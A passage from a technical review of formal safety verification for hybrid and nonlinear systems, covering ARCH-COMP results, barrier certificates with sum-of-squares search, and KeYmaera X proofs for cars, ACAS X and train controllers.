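The disadvantage is that separate calculations lose connections between variables. If the vehicle drives along a diagonal road, its two coordinates rise together, but a tool that tracks only the range of each coordinate has to include every combination, even positions far from the road. When the parts influence each other in a loop, the tool has to cut the loop and allow for the resulting error. Chen and Sankaranarayanan write that decomposition works for systems with hundreds of variables if the parts are loosely connected.

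Symmetry lets a tool reuse reachable sets it has already computed. The equations for a car on level ground are the same wherever the car is and whichever way it points, so a tool can compute the reachable set for one position and heading, then shift and rotate it to get the others. Sibai and colleagues used this to store and reuse results for systems with several vehicles. Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan computed sets in advance so that a monitor could look them up while a vehicle was moving. A slope or a steady wind would break the symmetry because the direction of travel would matter.

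In some systems, such as many traffic networks, a state that starts higher than another in every variable stays higher. Coogan and Arcak showed that simulating two opposite corners of a box of starting states then bounds all the others. Some nonlinear systems can also be turned into larger linear ones. In the system x' = x, y' = y + x², for example, we can introduce a new variable z = x², whose rate of change is 2z. The system with x, y and z is linear. However, there may be no finite list of new variables that works, and finding one can be difficult even if it exists.

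### How the competition works

Developers have compared their tools at ARCH-COMP every year since 2017. *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, by Abate, Althoff and colleagues, describes the format. Participants choose the problems together and adjust their own tools for each one, whereas software verification competitions often run tools on problems the developers have not seen. An evaluator then reruns the ARCH-COMP submissions, and the participants publish the results without ranking the tools.

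Abate and colleagues give practical reasons for this. The tools have different input formats and many settings, and choosing the settings takes expert knowledge that is hard to obtain. The organisers have never found anyone cheating, but several tools have obtained good results by accident, through an error in a model or specification. Other participants can inspect every submission, and they tend to scrutinise surprisingly good results.

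The competition therefore measures what a tool can do when its own developers run it. An engineer at a car company might get much worse results with the same tool on a similar problem.

### The 2026 nonlinear results

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the 2026 competition for nonlinear systems, in which six tools took part. CORA, JuliaReach, DynIbex and Ariadne compute flowpipes. The other two were KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, and PRoTECT, which searches for barrier certificates.

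The problem closest to a practical application is the traffic benchmark. A car follows a planned path through one traffic scenario, and a controller corrects its steering and acceleration whenever it strays. The model has ten variables. Five describe the car's steering angle, heading, speed and two position coordinates, and the other five describe where the car should be according to the plan. The equations are nonlinear because they contain sines, cosines and a tangent. Disturbances can change the acceleration by up to 0.3 metres per second squared, and the sensors measure each position coordinate to within 2 millimetres.

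The specification requires that the controller never request more steering or acceleration than the car can deliver, and that the car not hit an obstacle or leave the road. JuliaReach verified the benchmark in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573.

But JuliaReach solved an easier problem than the other two. The disturbances are supposed to vary freely over time, but JuliaReach does not support this, so its developers treated them as unknown constants. That covers a steady push on the car but not one that keeps changing direction.

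The remaining three tools produced no result. Ariadne does not yet support a plan whose control values change in steps. PRoTECT accepts only polynomial equations, which rules out the cosine. KeYmaera X completed a proof, but the proof failed a final check because of a bug that appeared when the developers moved the tool to a new version of its programming language. Only PRoTECT's limitation has much to do with the difficulty of the mathematics, and the other two problems are ordinary gaps and faults in research software.

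The table shows the times in seconds for the flowpipe tools on six of the seven problems. A dash means the tool had no result.

| Problem | Variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 10 | – | 152 | 573 | 32 (constant disturbances) |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme reactions, largest starting set | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
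| Predator and prey, with a circular guard | 2 | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 in algebraic equations | – | 299 | – | – |

Running time depends on more than the number of variables. CORA took almost four times as long on the oscillators as on the traffic benchmark, which has twice as many variables. For the enzyme reactions, the size of the starting set also made a large difference. DynIbex needed 12 seconds when each variable could start up to 0.01 away from its central value. With a distance of 0.1, it needed 1,820 seconds and had to split the starting set 64 times.

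Guards caused trouble even in small systems. In the spacecraft problem, which uses the original nonlinear equations, the abort can happen at any time within a 30-minute window. Ariadne cannot merge the resulting sets, and there were eventually too many for it to finish.

CORA was the only tool to solve the power grid problem. Its developers used their knowledge of power systems to divide the grid into two parts, but only to bound the linearisation error. They ran the rest of the analysis on the whole grid, because separating the parts completely would have lost too much information about how they affect each other. DynIbex could analyse only half a second of the required five seconds, even with reduced uncertainty.

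### Settings chosen by hand

The report also lists the settings used for each result. For the traffic benchmark, CORA's developers chose a time step of 0.005 seconds and allowed up to 20 generators per variable. JuliaReach's developers chose the degrees of two polynomials and an error tolerance of 3 × 10⁻¹¹. DynIbex's developers chose a numerical integration method, a precision of 10⁻¹² and a limit on the number of error terms.

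For the oscillators, developers had to do more than choose a few numbers. CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and added two artificial guards that are not part of the system. They placed these guards where crossing them would shrink the computed set. Without them, Geretti and colleagues write, the set "would explode in size". Placing such guards requires understanding both the oscillators and the algorithm. DynIbex's developers finished in a reasonable time by analysing only starting sets in which one variable was at an extreme value.

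CORA can choose its own settings for some problems, as it did for the enzyme reactions. Fewer people can use a tool that needs an expert to adjust it, even if the computation takes only a few minutes.

### What has improved

All of these tools except PRoTECT, which first took part in 2026, had competed on the same nonlinear problems a year earlier (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). JuliaReach's time fell from 168 seconds to 32 on the traffic benchmark and from 5.1 to 0.9 on the largest enzyme problem. Part of this gain may have recovered lost speed, since changes to the Julia language had slowed some of the tool's code and its developers had to rewrite it. CORA's time on the traffic benchmark hardly changed, from 150 seconds to 152, while DynIbex's rose from 357 to 573. KeYmaera X had a result in 2025, but only for the limits on steering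 and acceleration. Ariadne was unable to complete the traffic, oscillator and spacecraft problems in either year.

Over a longer period, tools for nonlinear systems have improved mostly by solving harder problems rather than problems with more variables. Abate and colleagues write that the participants did not particularly try to increase the number of variables, but that tools now routinely handle combinations of equations and large starting sets that used to be out of reach.

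Abate and colleagues report that tools for linear systems can handle several orders of magnitude more variables than in 2017, and the competition's organisers dropped a 48-variable model of a building in favour of larger problems. CORA took 2,447 seconds on the heat problem with 125,000 variables in 2025 (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*) and 1,193 seconds in 2026. The largest linear hybrid system in the competition, a model of a car's powertrain, had 51 variables in both years.

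However, the number of linear tools competing fell from nine in 2018 to two in 2026. Hylaa last competed in 2020 and SpaceEx in 2021.

The linear competition also tests whether tools can automatically solve randomly generated systems that their developers have never seen, without expert adjustment. Althoff and colleagues consider this the best guide to performance in practice, because most users lack the knowledge or time to adjust the algorithms. In 2025 the largest random system had 1,000 variables, and CORA solved it in 396 seconds. In 2026 CORA solved one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds. JuliaReach solved none with 500 or more variables that year, although it had solved the 1,000-variable system in 2025. These random systems have no guards, and the effects of any disturbance die out quickly. The nonlinear competition has no comparable test.

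## What does a barrier certificate prove, and why is one hard to find?

A barrier certificate is a function of the state whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. It can prove safety for unlimited time without computing the reachable set, whereas a flowpipe follows a system step by step and ends at a time limit. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) proposed the method for hybrid systems.

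### The three conditions

For a system with one mode, a function B is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system moves. Its rate of change, B', is zero or negative in every state, whatever the disturbances do.

If B starts at or below zero and never increases, it can never become positive, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

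Take a weight on a spring with friction, where x₁ is the position and x₂ the velocity. The equations are x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ − x₂. The weight starts anywhere in the unit disc, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and every position with x₁ ≥ 2 is unsafe. The function B = x₁² + x₂² − 2 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −1 in the starting states. In the unsafe states x₁² is at least 4, so B is at least 2. Its rate of change is

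B' = 2x₁x₁' + 2x₂x₂' = 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂²

which is never positive. In physical terms, x₁² + x₂² is twice the energy of the weight, and friction can only reduce it.

As with the thermostat's invariant, the proof does not require solving the differential equations, which helps because most nonlinear equations have no solution that anyone can write down. It also covers cases that a flowpipe with a time limit cannot. In one of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples, the starting region contains a point where the system can balance, like a pencil on its tip. States close to that point can take arbitrarily long to move away, so no time limit is long enough to cover all their behavior. A barrier certificate that is a polynomial of degree 4 still proves the system safe.

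The size of the starting set may also matter less for barrier certificates than for flowpipes. In the 2026 competition, PRoTECT, a tool that searches for barrier certificates, proved the seven-variable enzyme model safe for unlimited time. Geretti and colleagues report that it took 4.4 seconds for each of the three starting sets. The flowpipe tools had to cover only 20 units of time, but CORA's running time rose from 9 seconds for the smallest starting set to 248 seconds for the largest. JuliaReach, another flowpipe tool, was faster than PRoTECT on all three sets, but only over the limited period.

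Prajna and Jadbabaie also stated a less demanding version of the method, which requires B' to be zero or negative only where B = 0, since the state would have to cross that boundary to become unsafe. This version is wrong as printed, as an example in Prajna's *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005) shows. A point moves at constant speed, x' = 1, from −1 towards an unsafe region that begins at 1. Let B = x³, which is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region. B is zero only at x = 0, where B' = 3x² is also zero. So B meets every printed condition, but the point still reaches the unsafe region. Prajna's corrected version requires B' to be strictly negative wherever B = 0.

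### Switches, noise and impossible designs

A barrier certificate for a hybrid system needs one function for each mode and an extra condition for each switch. If the old mode's function is zero or negative just before a switch, the new mode's function must be zero or negative just after it.

The thermostat's upper limit of 22 degrees is a simple case. While the heater is off, we can use x − 21, which decreases as the room cools. While the heater is on, the constant −1 is enough, because the model never has the heater on above 21 degrees, so that mode contains no unsafe state. When the heater goes off at 21 degrees, x − 21 starts at exactly zero. The lower limit needs a similar pair of functions. Prajna also mentions a much larger application, to a NASA life-support system with six modes and ten continuous variables.

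Random disturbances need a different kind of certificate. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong with some tiny probability, almost any aircraft will fail a worst-case analysis. Prajna therefore bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state and nonnegative everywhere, and its expected value must never increase over time. If B starts at 0.03, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 3%, because a higher probability would push the average above 0.03. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) presents both the worst-case and random versions.

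A certificate can also prove that a design goal is impossible. Prajna and Jadbabaie took a three-variable system and asked whether any controller whose output has no more energy than its input could steer it from one small region to another. They treated the destination as the unsafe set and found a certificate, which proves that no such controller can steer the system there.

### Searching with sums of squares

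A physicist could guess B for the spring, but for less familiar systems a computer has to search for it. The usual method considers only polynomials. The user picks a degree, and the computer looks for suitable coefficients.

Each of the three conditions then requires some polynomial never to be negative in some region. Testing this is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. The search therefore uses a stricter requirement that is easier to test, namely that the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials. For the spring, the three conditions become:

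- Starting states: −B = 1 + (1 − x₁² − x₂²). The number 1 is a square, and the bracket is never negative in the unit disc.
- Unsafe states: B = (x₁ − 2)² + x₂² + 2 + 4(x₁ − 2). The last term is never negative when x₁ ≥ 2, and the rest is a sum of squares plus 2.
- Motion: −B' = 2x₂².

Anyone can check these equations by multiplying out the brackets, without knowing where they came from.

To check whether a polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares, the computer writes it as ZᵀQZ, where Z lists all products of the variables up to degree d and Q is a symmetric matrix of numbers. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv is never negative for any vector v. Searching for Q and the coefficients of B together is a semidefinite programming problem, for which efficient solvers exist. These solvers work well because the problem is convex,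 meaning that the average of two certificates is also a certificate, so they cannot get stuck on an answer that is only locally best.

The version that restricts B' only where B = 0 is not convex. Prajna and Jadbabaie handle it by fixing some unknowns, solving for the rest, and then swapping. They tried this on a model with three variables and two modes, in which a controller has to keep one variable below 5. The convex conditions proved safety only for disturbances up to 0.005. After two more rounds, the proof covered disturbances up to 1, as the specification required. However, this procedure can stop at a certificate that is not the best available.

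### How the cost grows

*Fast Verification of Control Barrier Functions via Linear Programming* (2022) explains that for a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, Q has C(n+d, d) rows, one for each entry in Z. For example, with two variables and degree 4, the entries are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so Q has 6 rows. The table gives the number of rows for larger cases.

| Variables | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
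|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 1,001 |
| 50 | 1,326 | 23,426 | 316,251 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4,598,126 |

The degree in the table can be higher than the degree of B. If B has degree 4 and the system's equations have degree 3, B' can have degree 6. With 50 variables, Q then has 23,426 rows, and the solver also has to match about 32 million coefficients across the two sides of the equation.

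For a fixed degree, the computation required grows polynomially with the number of variables, whereas the Hamilton–Jacobi grid grows exponentially. Prajna and Jadbabaie expected their method to scale better than many others for this reason, although their own examples had only two or three variables. But nobody knows in advance what degree a certificate will need. *Improving Efficiency and Scalability of Sum of Squares Optimization* (2017) warns that the computation can quickly become prohibitive as the degree and the number of variables increase.

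### Cheaper tests

Putting a stricter condition on Q that is easier to test can save computation. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) introduces two such conditions. The DSOS condition requires each diagonal entry to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This guarantees that Q is positive semidefinite, and linear programming can be used to search for matrices that meet the condition, which is much faster.

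However, DSOS rejects some sums of squares. The polynomial x² + 4xy + 5y² equals (x + 2y)² + y², but DSOS rejects it because the first row of its matrix is (1, 2), and the diagonal entry, 1, is less than 2. SDSOS accepts this polynomial because it allows rescaling the variables first. Substituting y = z/2 gives x² + 2xz + 1.25z², whose matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.25), which pass. SDSOS takes more computation than DSOS but less than the full method, and for larger matrices it also rejects some sums of squares.

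A certificate found in either of these ways is as valid as any other, but the search may miss one that the full method would find. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) describes how researchers used SDSOS to balance a model of a humanoid robot on one foot. The model had 30 state variables and 14 control inputs, too many for the standard sum-of-squares solvers of the time. These methods are less useful on small problems, where the full method gives better answers and takes only slightly longer.

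Another option is to exploit sparsity, as reachability tools do. If many pairs of variables never appear together in the same term, a program can replace the large matrix with several small ones. *Sparse sum-of-squares (SOS) optimization* (2018) proves that, for polynomials with a suitable sparsity pattern, the sparse method misses less than DSOS and SDSOS do. The sparse method should also scale better than the full one.

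### When the solver is slightly wrong

Semidefinite solvers use rounded arithmetic, and a tiny error can invalidate a certificate. Suppose a solver returned 1.0000001x₁² + x₂² − 2 for the spring. Its rate of change is 2x₂(0.0000001x₁ − x₂), which is positive when x₂ lies between zero and a ten-millionth of x₁. This violates the third condition, so the function is not a valid certificate, even though the spring is still safe.

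The usual repair is to round the solver's numbers to simpler ones, here 1.0000001 to 1, and then check the conditions exactly. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) uses symbolic checking. *Pegasus* (2020), which describes a tool that generates invariants, uses quantifier elimination, an exact procedure for deciding statements about polynomial inequalities. Exact methods are slow, and Dai and colleagues describe fully symbolic searches as very inefficient, so it makes sense to search with fast, rounded arithmetic and use exact arithmetic only for the check.

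Leaving a margin also helps. The function 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 3 is another certificate for the spring, and its rate of change is −x₁² − x₂². An error in the seventh decimal place of a coefficient cannot make this rate positive.

Current tools still have this problem. In the 2026 competition, PRoTECT found a certificate for the two coupled oscillators in 338 seconds. Geretti and colleagues report that the solvers were numerically unstable and that the certificate is valid only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. Without an exact check, such a result is good evidence of safety but not a proof.

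### Certificates that exist but are out of reach

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved that every safe system has a barrier certificate under fairly general conditions. The main condition is that some function strictly decreases along every possible motion in the region. This excludes regions that contain a resting point, though one can often cut out a small area around that point.

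The theorem guarantees only that a smooth function exists, and that function may not be a polynomial. For example, consider a thermostat whose heater is stuck on. The temperature follows x' = 5 − 0.1x, starting at 20 degrees and rising towards 50 without passing it, and every temperature above 50 is unsafe. B cannot increase as the temperature rises from 20 to 50, so it is still zero or negative at 50. But B must be positive just above 50, so it must be exactly zero from 20 to 50. A polynomial that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere, so no polynomial of any degree is a certificate for this system. A smooth function that is zero up to 50 and equals (x − 50)² above it meets all three conditions.

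With more margin, polynomials work again. If the unsafe region starts at 60 degrees, quadratics still fail, because any suitable quadratic has its minimum at 50 and so is higher at 20 than at 60. But the degree-4 polynomial that is zero at 20 and has slope (x − 50)(x − 30)² works. As the boundary of the unsafe region moves down towards 50, the required degree increases without bound. This fits Prajna's observation that low degrees are often enough when a system is "sufficiently" safe.

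Weakening the third condition can also help. Dai and colleagues credit Kong and colleagues with the version B' ≤ γB, where γ is a constant. If γ is negative, B may increase while it is below zero, but must slow down as it approaches zero. For the stuck heater, B = x − 50 gives B' = −0.1B, so this simple function is a certificate with γ = −0.1, even when the limit is exactly 50. Fixing γ in advance keeps the search convex. Dai and colleagues generalise the condition further, for instance by adding a term in B².

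A failed search therefore does not show that a system is unsafe, as Dai and colleagues point out. The degree may be too low, the conditions may be too strict, or the right polynomial may never be negative but still not be a sum of squares. A well-known polynomial of this kind is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) notes that proving a certificate exists, finding one and checking one are all hard in general.

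### Why PRoTECT missed the traffic benchmark

PRoTECT solved only two of the seven nonlinear problems in the 2026 competition, the enzyme reactions and the oscillators. It handles only polynomial equations, which ruled out the traffic benchmark. According to Geretti and colleagues, a reformulation might handle the sine in the car's equations, but PRoTECT cannot express the cosine. The benchmark's specification was also too complex for the tool. A problem that only required the car to keep to its lane might suit it better.

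In theory, a change of variables can remove the cosine. Prajna gives the example x' = eˣ. If y = eˣ, then y' = y², which is a polynomial. Similarly, if s and c are the sine and cosine of the heading ψ, then s' = cψ' and c' = −sψ'. But every new variable makes the matrix Q larger, and this change would not help with the specification.

PRoTECT also lacks some features that the theory has had for two decades. It could not be used on the spacecraft problem because it does not yet support switches between modes, which Prajna and Jadbabaie's method covers. Few groups build such tools. When PRoTECT's developers introduced it in *PRoTECT* (2024), they knew of only one other dedicated to barrier certificates, FOSSIL.

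### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate checks a controller that somebody has already designed. A control barrier function is for choosing safe actions while the machine is running. B is a control barrier function if, in every state where B is zero or negative, at least one available action gives

B' ≤ −αB

where α is a positive constant. This is Kong and colleagues' condition with γ = −α, except that the controller can now influence B'. As long as the controller always picks an action that meets the condition, B never becomes positive.

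Suppose a car is d metres from an obstacle, travels at v metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a natural choice is B = v²/10 − d. If the car's acceleration is u, then B' = v(1 + u/5). Take the condition B' ≤ −αB, with α = 0.5 and a speed of 20. At 100 metres from the obstacle, the condition allows any acceleration up to 2.5. At 60 metres the car must brake at 2.5 or more, and at 40 metres it must brake as hard as it can. A program called a safety filter can pass through commands from the driver or the ordinary controller when they meet the condition, and otherwise replace them with the nearest command that does.

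Control barrier functions can be as hard to find as barrier certificates. The simpler choice B = −d does not work for the car, because B' = v and no command can change the speed instantly. A designer also has to prove that a suitable action exists in every relevant state, not just those that come up in testing. *Fast Verification of Control Barrier Functions via Linear Programming* uses DSOS polynomials to check this.

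### Certificates from neural networks

Since polynomials can be too restrictive, researchers have also used neural networks as certificates. In principle, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single ReLU unit can compute max(0, x − 50), which separates the safe from the unsafe temperatures for the stuck heater. No polynomial can do this under the original conditions. The function has a corner at 50, but the temperature does not move there, so B still never increases.

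*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the general procedure. A program trains a neural network to meet the certificate's conditions at many sample states. A verifier must then prove that they hold at every state, because samples can miss a violation. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, the program can add that state to the samples and train again. FOSSIL uses a loop of this kind. Some researchers also train a second, smaller network to imitate the first, because smaller networks are easier to verify.

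Verification is usually the harder step. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions and is linear within each one, so a verifier can check the regions separately. One layer of 64 units can create up to 2,081 regions for a system with two variables, and up to about 184 billion for one with ten. In the version of the method that restricts B' only where B = 0, the verifier can skip every region that the boundary does not cross.

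An alternative is to bound the network's output over a whole box of states, and to split the box if the bounds are too loose. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this for control barrier functions by carrying linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. As in reachability analysis, splitting becomes impractical with many variables. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) combines the proof with a search for states that violate the conditions, which can rule out a bad candidate early.

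The network here serves only as the certificate. Verifying a network that controls the machine is a separate problem.

Language models can also propose certificates. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), a language model suggests a function and a sum-of-squares check tests whether it is valid. Wrong suggestions don't make the method unsound, provided that the check is exact. But the check still needs the matrix Q, which has the same number of rows no matter how B was found.

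## How far does theorem proving with human guidance go?

The tools in the last two sections search for a proof by themselves and fail if the proof does not have the form they look for. With a theorem prover, a person can supply the main idea, while the software checks every step and fills in the routine ones. KeYmaera and its successor, KeYmaera X, are theorem provers made for hybrid systems. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014) lists KeYmaera proofs about trains, cars, aircraft, obstacle-avoiding robots and robotic surgery.

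### A car that must stop in time

Both provers use differential dynamic logic. The user describes a system as a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary commands with differential equations. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the example of a car approaching an obstacle. Without the disturbances that they include, the program is

( ((?C; a := A) ∪ (a := −b)); t := 0; {p' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )*

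where p is the car's position, v its speed and a its acceleration.

- ?C; a := A means that the car may accelerate at rate A if condition C holds.
- ∪ means "or". The alternative, a := −b, is to brake at rate b, which the controller may always do.
- The part in braces moves the car according to its differential equations. This lasts for at most T seconds, the controller's longest reaction time, and the car never rolls backwards.
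- The star repeats everything any number of times.

If the obstacle is at position o, the safety claim is

o − p > v²/(2b) → [program] p < o

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". A car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the left side means that the car starts with enough room to brake.

That inequality can also serve as the inductive invariant. It holds at the start and it implies p < o, so the user only has to prove that one round of the program preserves it. Let m = o − p − v²/(2b) be the spare distance. While the car brakes, v' = −b, so

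m' = −p' − vv'/b = −v + v = 0

The spare distance stays constant, so if it was positive before, it stays positive. A property that the rates of change preserve in this way is called a differential invariant.

If the car accelerates for T seconds, it covers vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + AT. It must then still have room to brake, so the proof works only if

o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

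This is the condition C that the program needs. The designer does not have to know it in advance, because a proof attempt without it gets stuck at this inequality. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and reacts within 1 second. It needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes immediately, but it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 69.4 metres away. In Fulton and Platzer's full version, a disturbance can weaken the brakes. Losing up to 1 metre per second squared of braking raises the worst-case stopping distance from 40 to 50 metres.

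Every round preserves the invariant, so it holds after any number of rounds, and the proof needs no time limit. The proof also leaves A, b and T as symbols, so it covers a lorry with weak brakes as well as a sports car. A flowpipe tool would need numbers or ranges for all three.

The remaining work is mostly arithmetic. KeYmaera X reduces a claim to statements about polynomial inequalities and passes these to other software, such as Mathematica or Z3. Algorithms can decide all such statements in principle, but Mitsch and colleagues note that the worst-case running time is doubly exponential. They call this arithmetic the usual bottleneck in nontrivial proofs and say that getting past it often takes human expertise.

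### A problem that suits symbolic proof

One problem in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition was ideal for this approach. Robertson's model describes a reaction between three chemicals with concentrations x, y and z:

x' = −αx + βyz

y' = αx − βyz − γy²

z' = γy²

Some of these reactions are far faster than others, which makes the equations hard to solve numerically. The tools had to bound the sum x + y + z after 40 units of time to within 0.00001, for three choices of β and γ. The table shows the tools' running times in seconds.

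| Tool | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 111 | 450 | 594 |
| CORA | 151 | 239 | 310 |
| DynIbex | 831 | 5,589 | 6,432 |
| JuliaReach | 25 | 92 | 217 |
| KeYmaera X | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A single 326-step proof in KeYmaera X covered all three variants. Adding the three equations cancels every term on the right, so the rate of change of x + y + z is zero and the sum is a differential invariant. The proof holds for any values of α, β and γ, any starting concentrations and unlimited time. The flowpipe tools had to follow the reaction through thousands of small time steps while limiting the accumulated error. JuliaReach took 320,181 steps for the third variant.

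However, the proof shows nothing about any single concentration, such as whether y stays below a dangerous level. KeYmaera X did much worse on problems without such a convenient invariant. For the two coupled oscillators, Geretti and colleagues report that an early version of its method needed 54 million proof steps to cover 0.1 of the required 7 units of time, and managed this only after the developer had replaced an uncertain parameter with a fixed number. For the predator–prey model, KeYmaera X proved in 1.7 seconds that a certain quantity stays constant, but the arithmetic software could not determine whether the path crosses the circular guard.

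### Safe regions for ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores that its designers computed by optimisation. The table divides possible encounters into about 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore left the table out of the proof. For each piece of advice, they worked out where the other aircraft (the intruder) can be without any risk of a near collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then checked whether the real table gives each piece of advice only when the intruder is in the safe region for that advice.

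In the model, both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, and the intruder's vertical speed is constant. The pilot follows the advice after a limited delay, with at least a minimum vertical acceleration, but may climb or descend faster than advised. The model allows infinitely many flight paths, and the KeYmaera X proof covers all of them. As in the car example, the proof uses symbols instead of fixed numbers for delays, speeds and accelerations, so the result also applies to later versions of ACAS X.

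Jeannin and colleagues described each region in two ways and proved the descriptions equivalent. The first is the condition that the intruder is outside the danger zone at every future moment, which is convenient for a proof but slow to check. The second is a list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate immediately. The researchers had originally proved safety directly from the inequalities, which was much harder.

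Jeannin and colleagues showed their early results to the ACAS X designers, who objected that the regions were too strict. ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advice to avoid disturbing pilots, and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues then defined advice as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advice can still make it safe, and proved regions for safeable advice as well.

They compared these regions with version 13 of the table, which stores scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. They counted a violation when the table's advice failed the proved condition but some other advice would have met it.

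- Under the strict condition, they found about 15 billion violations among the 196 billion combinations in which no earlier advice was in force.
- Under the safeable condition, they found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. That is at most about 0.14% of all combinations.

Many of these violations are harmless. The proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and the full system resolved many of the strict violations by changing its advice later. But some revealed real faults. In one example, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead, 600 feet higher, and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both continue, they pass more than 400 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb", and a pilot who obeys levels off almost exactly at the height where the intruder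 arrives 20 seconds later. The ACAS X team had found the same fault independently by simulation and was already correcting it.

So the proof did not establish that ACAS X is safe. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because the real system also interpolates between the stored points and has imperfect sensors. In practice, the work produced a precise standard for judging the table and difficult encounters for the designers to test.

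### A manoeuvring intruder

An intruder may also turn or climb, perhaps because its pilot is trying to avoid the same collision. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer modelled the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently. They proved that a pilot who receives suitable advice can avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within fixed limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a much more agile aircraft.

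They also counted the steps in their proof scripts as a rough measure of human work. The simplest model, with a straight-flying intruder and advice that must be safe forever, took 163 steps, and KeYmaera X checked the proof in 18 seconds. The model that allowed for later advice took 3,402 steps and about 30 minutes. The next model also let the intruder change its vertical speed, but took only 2,782 steps because they had learned from the earlier proof how to organise the cases. For an intruder that turns horizontally, they proved safety only in the simplest setting.

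Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin write in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) that the original ACAS X proof took "significant manual effort". Jeannin and colleagues report that most of their effort on that proof went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables. Kheterpal and colleagues automated one step, which turns a statement about every future moment into inequalities that a computer can check. Their method works for motion in two dimensions.

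### Trains with slow brakes

A train controller has the same task as the car, except that the obstacle is the end of the track it is permitted to use. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (Rashid, Siddique and Tahar, 2020) describes an early KeYmaera proof for the European Train Control System, which covered safety and several other properties. But *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) reports that the proofs for the European and Chinese systems ignored slopes, curves, resistance and the behaviour of air brakes. A freight train's brakes reach full force only gradually, as the change in air pressure travels along the train. A controller proved safe on the assumption that the track is level, or that the brakes reach full force immediately, can overshoot on a real railway.

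Kabra and colleagues included all four effects. Their controller lets the train drive freely if the remaining distance exceeds an estimated stopping distance, and otherwise brakes. For the car, the stopping distance was a simple formula. For the train, even without air brakes, the exact solution contains trigonometric functions, and no algorithm can decide all statements about those, so Kabra and colleagues designed polynomials that never underestimate the stopping distance. A larger estimate is easier to prove correct but makes trains brake too early, so they began with a simple one and refined it for each effect in turn.

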